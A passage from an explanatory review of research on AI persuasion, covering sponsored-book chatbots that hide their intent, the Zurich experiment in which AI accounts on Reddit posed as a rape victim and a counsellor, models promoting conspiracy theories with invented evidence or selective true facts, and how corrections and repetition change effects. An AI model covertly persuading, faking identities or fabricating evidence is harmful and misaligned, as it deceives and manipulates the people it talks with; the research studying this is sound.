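| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

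Only 15 percent of people who used the chatbot that hid its intent noticed any bias. Most of those who noticed could name a promoted book, so people failed to detect the promotion mainly because they never became suspicious.

The warning and labels protected shoppers much less than warnings protected people in the political experiments, and the small drop in sponsored choices could have been due to chance. Shoppers may not mind a sales pitch, since a sponsored book can suit them as well as any other. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, most people who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still preferred it.

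Hiding its intent also made the chatbot less persuasive. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The chatbot that didn't hide its intent raised that figure by 41 percentage points, and the one that did raised it by only 21. There was a similar trade-off with the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks. Few users became suspicious, but it had little effect on their views.

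Warnings may not help if the persuasion doesn't look like an argument. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues while an AI offered slanted suggestions for finishing their sentences. Their views shifted toward the position the suggestions favored. According to The Transmitter, warning people beforehand didn't prevent the shift, and explaining it afterwards didn't undo it. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase may come to think of the idea as their own and not notice that they are being persuaded.

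### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where everyone expects other members to try to change their minds. Members knew the comments were meant to persuade them, but not that an AI wrote them. An AI label might have mattered more here than with a chatbot that hides its goal. An account that claims to speak as a trauma counsellor offers its experience as evidence, and a label would have revealed that the experience was invented.

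*META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum moderators' public statement, describes how the accounts worked. One AI model read the earlier posts of the person who had started a discussion and inferred that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The accounts then tailored their arguments to these details. They also posed as a rape victim and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but the moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the forum's members on 26 April.

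The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that telling people would have made the study impossible. They said they had reviewed every comment for harm. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers had switched to personalized ones without consulting it again.

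The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised to consult communities before such studies in future. It said it could not legally block publication, and considered the risks minimal and the findings valuable. Outside researchers were harsher. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025).

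The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion with downloaded posts from the same forum, without deceiving anyone. But that approach can't show whether members of a live forum would recognize an AI.

The Zurich data can't show how much the deception helped, because no comparison group saw similar comments labeled as AI. The accounts also combined invented identities, personal data and well-written arguments, any of which could explain their success, and the researchers changed their method partway through. They measured success by the marks that members publicly award when a comment changes their view. Members award these right away, so the marks don't show whether anyone still held the new view a week later. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics in 1,532 of the comments, but analyzing the text can't establish which tactics changed minds.

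### Repeated contact and accurate advice

None of the political experiments tested whether a warning still works after weeks of contact with the same AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suspect that people would get used to the disclosure in their study. A notice that appears in every conversation could become as easy to ignore as a cookie banner. But people who often meet AI persuaders might also get better at recognizing them.

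The closest evidence comes from a repetitive task in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. People classified 60 images of tissue for an imaginary disease with help from an AI that made systematic errors, and then 25 more without it. A general warning about AI errors made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias, but warned people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who had worked without it. The task took place in one session, and participants could have spotted the errors by looking at the images, whereas someone who hears a selective political argument has no such easy way to check it.

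A warning can also make people reject good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their messages about bias made people less likely to give up beliefs that most economists consider false. Nobody has yet shown whether warnings about persuasive intent do the same. Encouragingly, Orchinik and Rand found that their warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, but they didn't test it on an AI that was correcting a factual error.

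Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on how often conversations with AI are misleading. Suppose each conversation moves people 10 points, and three in four move them toward the truth while the rest move them away. On average, a conversation moves people 5 points toward the truth, and a warning that halves the effect of every conversation reduces that to 2.5. If three in four conversations were misleading, people would move 5 points away from the truth on average, and the same warning would reduce that to 2.5.

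*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of inoculation in which people play the part of an AI model in training and see how it learns to persuade. Afterwards, 274 participants talked with a chatbot that asked for charity donations, one that asked for money without giving a cause, or one that promoted certain hotels. Across the three, the odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42 percent lower than among people who had watched a video on the history of AI. Ideally, training would make people resist only the persuaders that deserve it, but fewer people gave to the charity too. Among those who still gave money, trained participants gave the charity more on average than the video group did ($72 against $63) and gave less to the chatbot that named no cause ($43 against $61). This may be a sign of better judgment, though the groups were small and the averages leave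 out everyone who refused to give.

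## Whether accurate arguments beat false ones, and whether corrections work

The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that accurate arguments convince more people than false ones, and that corrections of false claims work. Experiments support the claim about corrections better than the claim about accurate arguments. When people are unsure what to believe, an AI allowed to lie can push them toward a conspiracy theory about as far as it can push them away from it. A prompt, detailed correction can reverse this effect, but corrections in ordinary life are usually slower and less complete.

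### Why truth might win an argument

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than we tend to assume. According to *Not Born Yesterday*, a University of New England notice for one of his talks, humans have psychological mechanisms for evaluating what others tell them and rejecting what is false or harmful. His evidence includes the failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns.

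If people can tell strong arguments from weak ones, true claims should usually win, because more good evidence supports them. Jones and Bergen (2024) add in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that a true explanation is consistent with itself, while someone defending a false one may have to hide or explain away contradictions.

The main counterargument is that a deceiver can use whatever people find most convincing, while an honest persuader has to stick to the truth. Suppose a resident asks whether a new phone mast is making people ill. An honest adviser can cite only the studies that exist, which may be dull and full of qualifications. A dishonest one can invent a study of 4,000 households in the next county. The resident can't check either answer during the conversation, so the invented study may well sound more convincing.

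### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI promotes and debunks conspiracy theories in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned an AI to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. Because everyone started out undecided, the researchers could compare promoting with debunking without also comparing believers with skeptics. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true.

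In the first study, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Conversations typically lasted about five minutes. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was well within the margin of error.

Very large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory. Sixteen percent of people in that group moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case in favor. The AI persuaded many people that their theory might have some merit, and persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

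Compared with people who heard the accurate case, people who heard the misleading one also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative, found it less adversarial, and trusted AI more afterward. This may be because participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the AI making the accurate case had to disagree with them.

The table gives the results for six versions of the experiment. The last column shows what share of the AI's checkable claims for the theory were rated false in the fact-check.

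| AI model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

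The safeguards in standard GPT-4o made no detectable difference. Making more false claims didn't obviously help either, since Claude raised belief the most with about half the share of false claims that Gemini or Grok made. This fits the earlier British experiments, where telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

In a seventh version, unlike the others, belief fell by 14 points, because GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory that the researchers had told it to promote. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of instruction. This protects people who use that model, but a campaigner can choose another one.

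### Misleading people with true facts

In the third study, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its case against the theories remained about as persuasive as before, but its case for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

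When the AI did promote the theory, it still had 64 percent of the effect it had without the restriction. It could emphasize suggestive facts, leave out context, or arrange true statements to imply something false. For example, an AI might truthfully tell someone that a government once experimented on its own citizens, that officials kept the files closed for decades, and that planes often leave trails over the listener's town. A fact-checker could not mark any of these statements as false.

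In the first two studies, most of the claims made for the conspiracy theories were also accurate. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief rose by about 11 points. The instruction to be truthful gave the truth an advantage, but only because the researchers imposed it, and people running a one-sided campaign have no reason to do so.

### What people are willing to repeat

Accurate arguments did much better when the measure was what people would post publicly. In the fourth study, participants drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in favor rose by only about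 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Gemini produced no clear change.

People seem cautious about publicly repeating something that might be false. The difference appeared even among those whose private belief hadn't moved toward the AI's position.

This matters for collective judgment because people pass on what they hear. Suppose two AIs each move their listeners by 12 points, one toward a false belief and the other away from it. If each point of change in a misled listener produces another 0.1 points among friends, who pass on the same fraction in turn, the total change is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 13 points. If correctly informed listeners and their friends pass on 0.3 points per point instead, the total is about 17.

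However, nobody published these posts, and being wrong about a conspiracy theory is more embarrassing than being wrong about a tax, so people may be more willing to share a misleading claim that sounds respectable.

### Whether knowledge helps people resist

Quiz questions offer a cleaner test because each has a correct answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them toward a right or wrong answer. People gave the answer Claude argued for 89 percent of the time when it was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, the figures were 85 and 35 percent.

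These numbers overstate the advantage of truth, because some people would have answered correctly without any help. If 70 percent would have, Claude's honest arguments raised the share of right answers by 19 points, and its dishonest ones raised the share of wrong answers by 16. Whatever the baseline, the gap between honest and dishonest persuasion was about 7 points smaller for Claude than for humans.

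Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that being right made more difference to an AI's persuasiveness when people were surer of their own answers. Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. When the AI disagreed with people whose confidence was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, it was only about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade them if it was right than if it was wrong. When their confidence was 90, the difference was about 17 percentage points.

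Almost all of this advantage came from people who were confident and correct. As confidence rose from 50 to 90, the AI's estimated success rate at talking people out of a right answer fell from 82 to 60 percent, while its success rate at talking them out of a wrong one fell only from 83 to 77 percent. But confidence alone was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45 percent of answers given with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong. The protection probably came from knowledge that let people notice something wrong with the argument.

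This could explain why Costello and colleagues found so little advantage for truth, since they deliberately recruited people who were unsure. It also fits the earlier evidence that chatbots sway voters more on unfamiliar questions.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust an AI that misleads them. Each participant had four conversations with an AI that was always right or always wrong, then a fifth on a question they were very unsure about. When the researchers revealed the correct answer each time, the reliable AI persuaded people 95 percent of the time in the last conversation, and the unreliable one 61 percent. When they didn't, the figures were 90 and 89 percent. In politics, nobody reveals the correct answer after each conversation, and many questions don't have one.

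### Correcting a deception

It would have been unethical to leave participants believing a conspiracy theory that an AI had just promoted. Costello and colleagues therefore told everyone who had heard the case for one that the AI might have used false or invented information. These participants then had a second conversation, in which a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the first.

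In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below the starting level. One participant's belief in the theory that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behavior rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

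This is good evidence that people don't cling to a belief just because an AI has argued them into it. But the conditions were close to ideal for a correction. The correction came within minutes, before people had repeated the claims to anyone or built other opinions on them. The correcting AI had a full transcript and the first AI's instructions, so it could rebut the specific claims people had heard. People also learned that the first AI was trying to mislead them, which gave them a reason to doubt everything it had said. Because everyone received both the disclosure and the rebuttal before rating their belief again, we can't tell how much each contributed.

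The correction also reached every person who needed it. If a campaign raised belief by 13.6 points and a correction this strong reached a quarter of the people misled, their average belief would still be almost 9 points above where it started. The correction would have to reach about 71 percent of them to bring the average back to its starting point.

### Retracted claims and ordinary fact-checks

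Psychologists have studied less favorable conditions for decades. In a standard experiment, described in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says they did not cause the fire. When researchers ask what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the liquids. The correction reduces how much people rely on the false report, but they often still blame the liquids more than people who never read it.

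Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It can occur even when people remember the correction, as *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* notes. This may be because a bare retraction leaves part of the story unexplained. Someone who learns that the chemicals weren't to blame still wants to know why the warehouse exploded. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites research showing that a correction works better if it supplies another explanation, such as arson.

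Warning people beforehand doesn't reliably stop false content from influencing them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) had people watch fabricated videos in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral wrong. The videos still influenced viewers who had read an explicit warning that they were fake.

Still, ordinary fact-checks reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, and work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. They have worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some early studies suggested that corrections could strengthen false beliefs, but according to *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence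 Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, many of these results failed to replicate.

*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* cites an analysis of many experiments in which corrections had a moderate effect on average but worked less well against political claims and marketing. Speed is also a problem. A chatbot can make a dozen claims in a few minutes, and the paper reports that professional fact-checkers may need hours or days to assess one.

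People can also return to a false belief after it has been corrected. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* links this to forgetting. Corrections lasted longest when they showed both the false headline and the true one, mostly because this helped people recognize later that they had seen a correction.

### Why AI is good at debunking

AI could make corrections faster, since it can immediately answer a person's own version of a false belief. *Just the Facts* tested which features of these conversations matter. Its 2,193 participants already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average starting belief of about 81 out of 100. In the first of two studies, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

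| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told people the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be brief, which halved its word count | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing facts, clearly weakened the effect. The AI turned instead to stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, which had little effect. The study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 points, so some of the other features may matter a little.

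The result in the second row differs from the political experiments, where disclosing the AI's instructions or warning people about manipulation roughly halved the AI's influence. A loss that large was unlikely in this study. If disclosure generally weakens poorly supported or one-sided cases more than well-supported ones, it would give accurate arguments some of the advantage they otherwise lack. But the disclosures also differed, since people in this study learned only that the AI was trying to change their minds, while those in the UK political experiment also saw that it had been told to hide its goal.

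In the second study, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect. One message is easier to deliver than a conversation, but someone still has to find out what the person believes and why. In the experiment, participants had already explained this in writing.

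Debunking seems to work because of the facts it presents, but the conspiracy experiments show that invented facts can work too. A human expert with the same evidence might do as well as the AI, though few people know enough about every theory someone might bring up.

### Conspiracy theories about breaking news

Debunking should be hardest just after a shocking event, when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment from the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, and another from about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first included 472 people who held a conspiratorial view of the event, and the second 1,042.

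Conversations with an AI left belief in these theories about 7 points lower than a chat on an unrelated topic did. In each experiment, they also left belief about 6 points lower than a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information and links to news reports did. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked people what would support their suspicions, and encouraged them to use credible sources.

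The evidence that the conversations made people more skeptical of later conspiracy theories was weak. Two months after the first experiment, participants who had talked with the debunking AI were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. But people who had discussed Kirk's killing were no less inclined to see a conspiracy behind a later church shooting. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* likewise found that such conversations don't give people a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones. Each new false claim may therefore need its own correction.

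AI debunkers can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 conversations, the AI told people that Kirk had not been killed. Costello, Rabb and colleagues point out that some unfolding events may turn out to involve real conspiracies. If officials were hiding something, an AI instructed to argue against every such suspicion would argue only for the false side, and people who were merely unsure would have little protection against it.

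## How fast persuasion fades and what repetition changes

The fifth premise of the optimistic argument is that much of the change a message produces fades before anyone votes, buys or bets. This is largely true of political advertising, which loses most of its effect within days. The effects of conversations with AI seem to fade more slowly, and in several studies a third or more of the change remained about a month later. An AI could also renew the effect by talking to the same person every week, but researchers have barely tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

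### How long advertising lasts

In January 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomize when its television advertisements started in 18 media markets and how often they ran. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues tracked the results by polling about 1,000 registered voters a day (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points better in weeks when the advertisements aired. The following week, their effect was −0.17 points, or practically zero. At full volume, the advertising cost less than $5 per voter it moved, but the gain vanished before the March primary.

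Persuasive effects typically fade over a few days. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential race to the advertisements that had run in each person's area. They estimate that an advertisement lost half its effect in about four days, although a small part lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one to two days, and they found no lasting effect. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the formula used to model the decay. For the presidential race, one formula gave a half-life of two days and another gave 11.

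Advertising that fades this fast can still decide an election if it runs late enough. Hill and colleagues studied actual votes in 2000 and found that each viewing on the day before the election had about 28 times as much effect as a viewing in the previous six weeks. They also estimate that a candidate who ran two advertisements a day for six weeks while an opponent ran one would gain 2.9 percentage points in a presidential race, about half of it from the final week, and 2.6 points in the lower races.

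### What follow-up surveys find after AI conversations

The table shows how much of the immediate effect remained when researchers contacted people again.

| Study | What people discussed | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media, with a chatbot that secretly favored it | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policy issues, with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
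| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy issues, with newer AI models | 5–10 months | 14% |
| The same experiments | The same issues, with human persuaders | 5–10 months | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The election experiments fit this pattern. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month. In the American experiment, the chatbots had moved opposing voters by only a few points, so about 1 point would remain.

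In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from their contests between AI and human persuaders. AI had initially moved these people by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that effect remained after a median of ten months. The uncertainty range for the remaining effect was 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the estimate that 14 percent of the effect lasted is rough. In the charity experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later and asked how much they would donate. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

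Persuasion doesn't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 40 percent of the effect remained after each month, only about 0.01 percent would remain after ten months, far less than the 14 percent observed. The two British studies used different AI models and participants, but a gap that large suggests most of the change disappears quickly while a small part lasts much longer. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern in the effects of presidential advertising.

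One well-known experiment detected no fading. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo argue against conspiracy theories that participants already believed. In the first of its two studies, three rounds of conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points compared with a chat about something else, and belief had not detectably risen again after ten days or two months.

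The exact numbers call for some caution. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal issued an expression of concern after Costello and colleagues found inconsistencies in their data. They had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently. They released corrected data in September 2026 and still report a drop of about 20 percent that lasted two months.

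The debunking study differed from the others in many ways, including that it dealt with factual beliefs instead of policy preferences, so comparing them can't establish that accurate arguments last longer than one-sided ones. If they did, the truth would have an advantage over time that it lacks in a single conversation. A fair test would measure how long people keep a false belief that an AI has just given them. No such test exists, because in the experiments where AI promoted conspiracy theories, the researchers corrected everyone within minutes.

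AI can also make people less sure of a view without changing it. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had GPT-4 challenge people's opinions on subjects such as housing and immigration, reinforce them, or discuss them neutrally. Challenges lowered confidence by about 4 percentage points on average, and the effect was still present 10 to 21 days later. Reinforcement raised confidence less reliably. A small loss of confidence wouldn't change a vote by itself, but it might make the next argument more effective.

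### Why a conversation might last longer than an advertisement

Hill and colleagues explain fading by how people form opinions. Sometimes people answer a question with whatever comes to mind, so an advertisement affects them only while they remember it. At other times they judge each argument as they hear it and update an overall opinion, which can last after they forget the argument. Judging arguments this way takes more effort than most people give an advertisement. Perry's main television spot showed sweeping landscapes and expressed his pride in Texas, which gave viewers little to think through.

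A conversation requires more thought than reading because people have to write replies, but a detailed argument may have a lasting effect even if people only read it. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that reading an opinion article moved people by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or roughly 8 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and that the effect lasted at least a month.

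Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that AI's effects fade faster than those of human persuaders. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, though the estimate for humans is too imprecise to show that AI's effects last longer. There was reason to expect faster fading, because an AI that sends several hundred words at once gives people little time to examine each claim, and opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to be less stable.

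The effects of advertising probably faded faster partly because voters in those studies were in the middle of a campaign, with news and rival advertisements arriving every day. Someone who discusses an obscure policy with a chatbot may hear nothing more about it before the follow-up survey. In a contested referendum, the effect of a conversation might fade faster than the chatbot studies suggest.

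### People who miss the follow-up

Follow-up surveys can overstate how long persuasion lasts because they include only the people who come back. Suppose a chatbot moves 1,000 people by 10 points, and the 600 who return a month later still show a 5-point change. Retention appears to be 50 percent. If the other 400 have gone back to their original views, the average change across all 1,000 is 3 points, and true retention is 30 percent. People who return may be more interested in the subject, which could make the change last longer for them.

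In the conspiracy study, 14 percent of participants missed the follow-up. To test how much this might matter, Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had returned to their original beliefs. The estimated effect fell to 12.7 points, still a large reduction in belief. They ran this check before the data correction.

More people dropped out by the ten-month survey, which reached about 69 percent of the original participants. If the effect had disappeared in everyone who dropped out, the remaining 1.9 points would fall to about 1.3. People who had talked with an AI returned at a similar rate to those who had talked with a human, so dropout probably doesn't explain why AI still had the larger effect. In Sevi and Mekik's research, 1,293 people took part in both surveys. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports 1,968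 participants in total, so about a third may have missed the second survey.

### What weekly contact would add up to

Suppose each contact with an AI moves a person 3 points and 60 percent of the accumulated change survives each week. Four weeks after a single contact, 3 × 0.6⁴, or about 0.4 points, remain. With weekly contact, the change just after the second contact is 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8 points, and after the third it is 3 + 0.6 × 4.8 = 5.9. It keeps rising until each week's loss equals the 3 points that the next contact adds. This happens at:

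**3 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 7.5 points**

The persuasive effect then falls to 4.5 points by the end of each week and returns to 7.5 at the next contact. By the fifth contact, the effect reaches more than 90 percent of that 7.5-point peak.

The table compares three retention rates. Keeping 30 percent a week roughly matches the four-day half-life of presidential advertising's effect, and keeping 80 percent roughly matches the share of the effect that remained a month after the 2025 British conversations.

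| Change kept each week | Left four weeks after one contact | Level just after each weekly contact | Left four weeks after weekly contact stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02 points | 4.3 points | 0.03 points |
| 60% | 0.4 points | 7.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 80% | 1.2 points | 15 points | 6.1 points |

If persuasion fades quickly, a campaign has to continue until people vote, and opinion recovers soon after the campaign stops. A campaign whose effects fade slowly builds a larger lead that lasts for weeks.

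This calculation assumes that every contact adds 3 points, which is unrealistic when contacts are frequent. Someone who keeps 60 percent of the effect after a week keeps about 93 percent after a day, so daily contact would eventually move them 43 points. One reason this is too high is that people have less room to move as they approach full agreement. If someone starts at 50 out of 100 and each contact closes 6 percent of the remaining distance to 100, the first contact still adds 3 points. Weekly contact then levels off at a gain of 6.9 points instead of 7.5, but daily contact levels off at 24 instead of 43. Even 24 is probably too high, because a person who has heard an argument 20 times has little left to learn from it.

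### Whether repeated messages add up

The latest message may largely replace earlier ones. Hill and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Mitchell in which people learned one new position of a fictitious candidate each week and then rated the candidate. Their ratings depended mostly on the newest position. The effects of repeated contacts therefore may not simply add up, although this experiment used different pieces of information rather than repeated arguments for one side.

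Repeated contact can still help a persuader even if the effects don't accumulate. Suppose each contact only restores the person to 3 points above their original view. The change then falls to 1.8 points by the end of the week and returns to 3 at the next contact, so it never disappears. Hill and colleagues similarly argue that wartime propaganda and arguments between political parties may maintain opinions because the messages never stop.

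Repeating a claim can also make it seem truer. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students judge the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated statements they had seen before as truer, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and usually explain it by saying that familiar statements are easier to process. In later experiments, the first repetition had the largest effect and further ones added progressively less.

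Too much repetition can make a message less persuasive, which advertisers call wear-out. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty found in 1979 that people agreed more with a message after hearing it three times than once, but less after hearing it five times. By then they had begun to find it tedious and think of objections.

An AI could delay wear-out by presenting a different argument each time, whereas a television campaign has only a few advertisements. But varied arguments wouldn't make any single claim more familiar, so the AI would lose some of the illusory truth effect. It would also eventually run out of good arguments.

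Repeated contact might also change how people feel about the AI itself. Velez and colleagues gave participants a month to get used to their chatbot, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over that time. The increase was small, and there was no comparison group that didn't use the chatbot. If trust kept growing, later conversations could be more persuasive than earlier ones, although the effect of the covert arguments that followed did not clearly build up over eight weeks.

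### Studies with more than one session

Very few studies have followed people through several conversations with an AI, and even fewer could show whether open persuasion accumulates. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The AI remembered earlier conversations for some people, had their survey answers for others, and had neither for the rest. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to them more than personalization did. That makes repeated contact worth studying, but the AI gave advice and didn't try to move everyone toward one position on an issue.

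Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a sustained argument in *Talk2AI*. Italian adults discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with an AI once a week for four weeks, keeping the same topic and AI model throughout. Each conversation had ten turns. The researchers told the AI to point out fallacies in people's arguments and keep them from changing the subject. After each session, people rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

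These ratings can't show how far an AI could push opinion over a month. The researchers didn't assign the AI a side to argue for, and people can misjudge how much their own views have changed. The researchers also didn't describe a comparison group that had only one conversation, or none. To measure whether the effect accumulates, researchers would need to assign some people to one openly persuasive conversation and others to a weekly series of them on the same subject, then survey both groups long after the last session. Hackenburg and colleagues also call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

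Many people also drop out before the series ends. In the Italian study, 814 of the 2,644 people who registered (about 31 percent) completed all four conversations. A campaign with the same dropout rate would lose much of the benefit of repetition. If weekly contact kept the remaining 31 percent at 7.5 points from their original views and everyone else returned to theirs, the average change across the whole group would be about 2.3 points.

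## What happens when the other side answers

When a persuasion campaign lasts for months, its opponents have time to reply. Optimists about AI persuasion expect those replies to push opinion back, and experiments largely support them when both sides reach the same people with equally convincing arguments. But many people hear only one side of a real campaign. Its opponents may have less money or not know what it has told people in private, and some campaigns have no organized opponent.

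### Hearing one framing or both

Framing an issue means presenting it in terms of one consideration, such as its cost or fairness. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked people whether they would let a hate group hold a political rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85 percent said yes, compared with 45 percent when it stressed public safety.

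Earlier framing experiments mostly gave people one side, although in politics people often hear both. When Sniderman and Theriault presented opposing framings together, their effects largely cancelled out, and people tended to choose the position that fitted their existing values.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, found that the effect of hearing both sides depends on how strong the arguments are. They first had people rate arguments for and against policies such as a limit on urban growth. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly offset each other, but a strong argument beat a weak one, even if people heard the weak one more often. A weak reply could even push people further toward the strong argument. Answering a chatbot's strong argument with a weak one might therefore be less effective than not answering at all.

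In these experiments, a strong argument was one people found convincing, whether or not it was accurate, so a false argument can offset a true one.

### When the reply comes later

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks passed between opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

Suppose a campaign moves people 5 points. Three weeks later, when only 40 percent of that effect (2 points) remains, a reply moves them 5 points the other way. They are now 3 points on the reply's side of where they started. If the campaign contacts them again with the same effect as before, they move back to its side. An AI persuader can keep contacting people until the polls close, while a volunteer group may manage only one reply.

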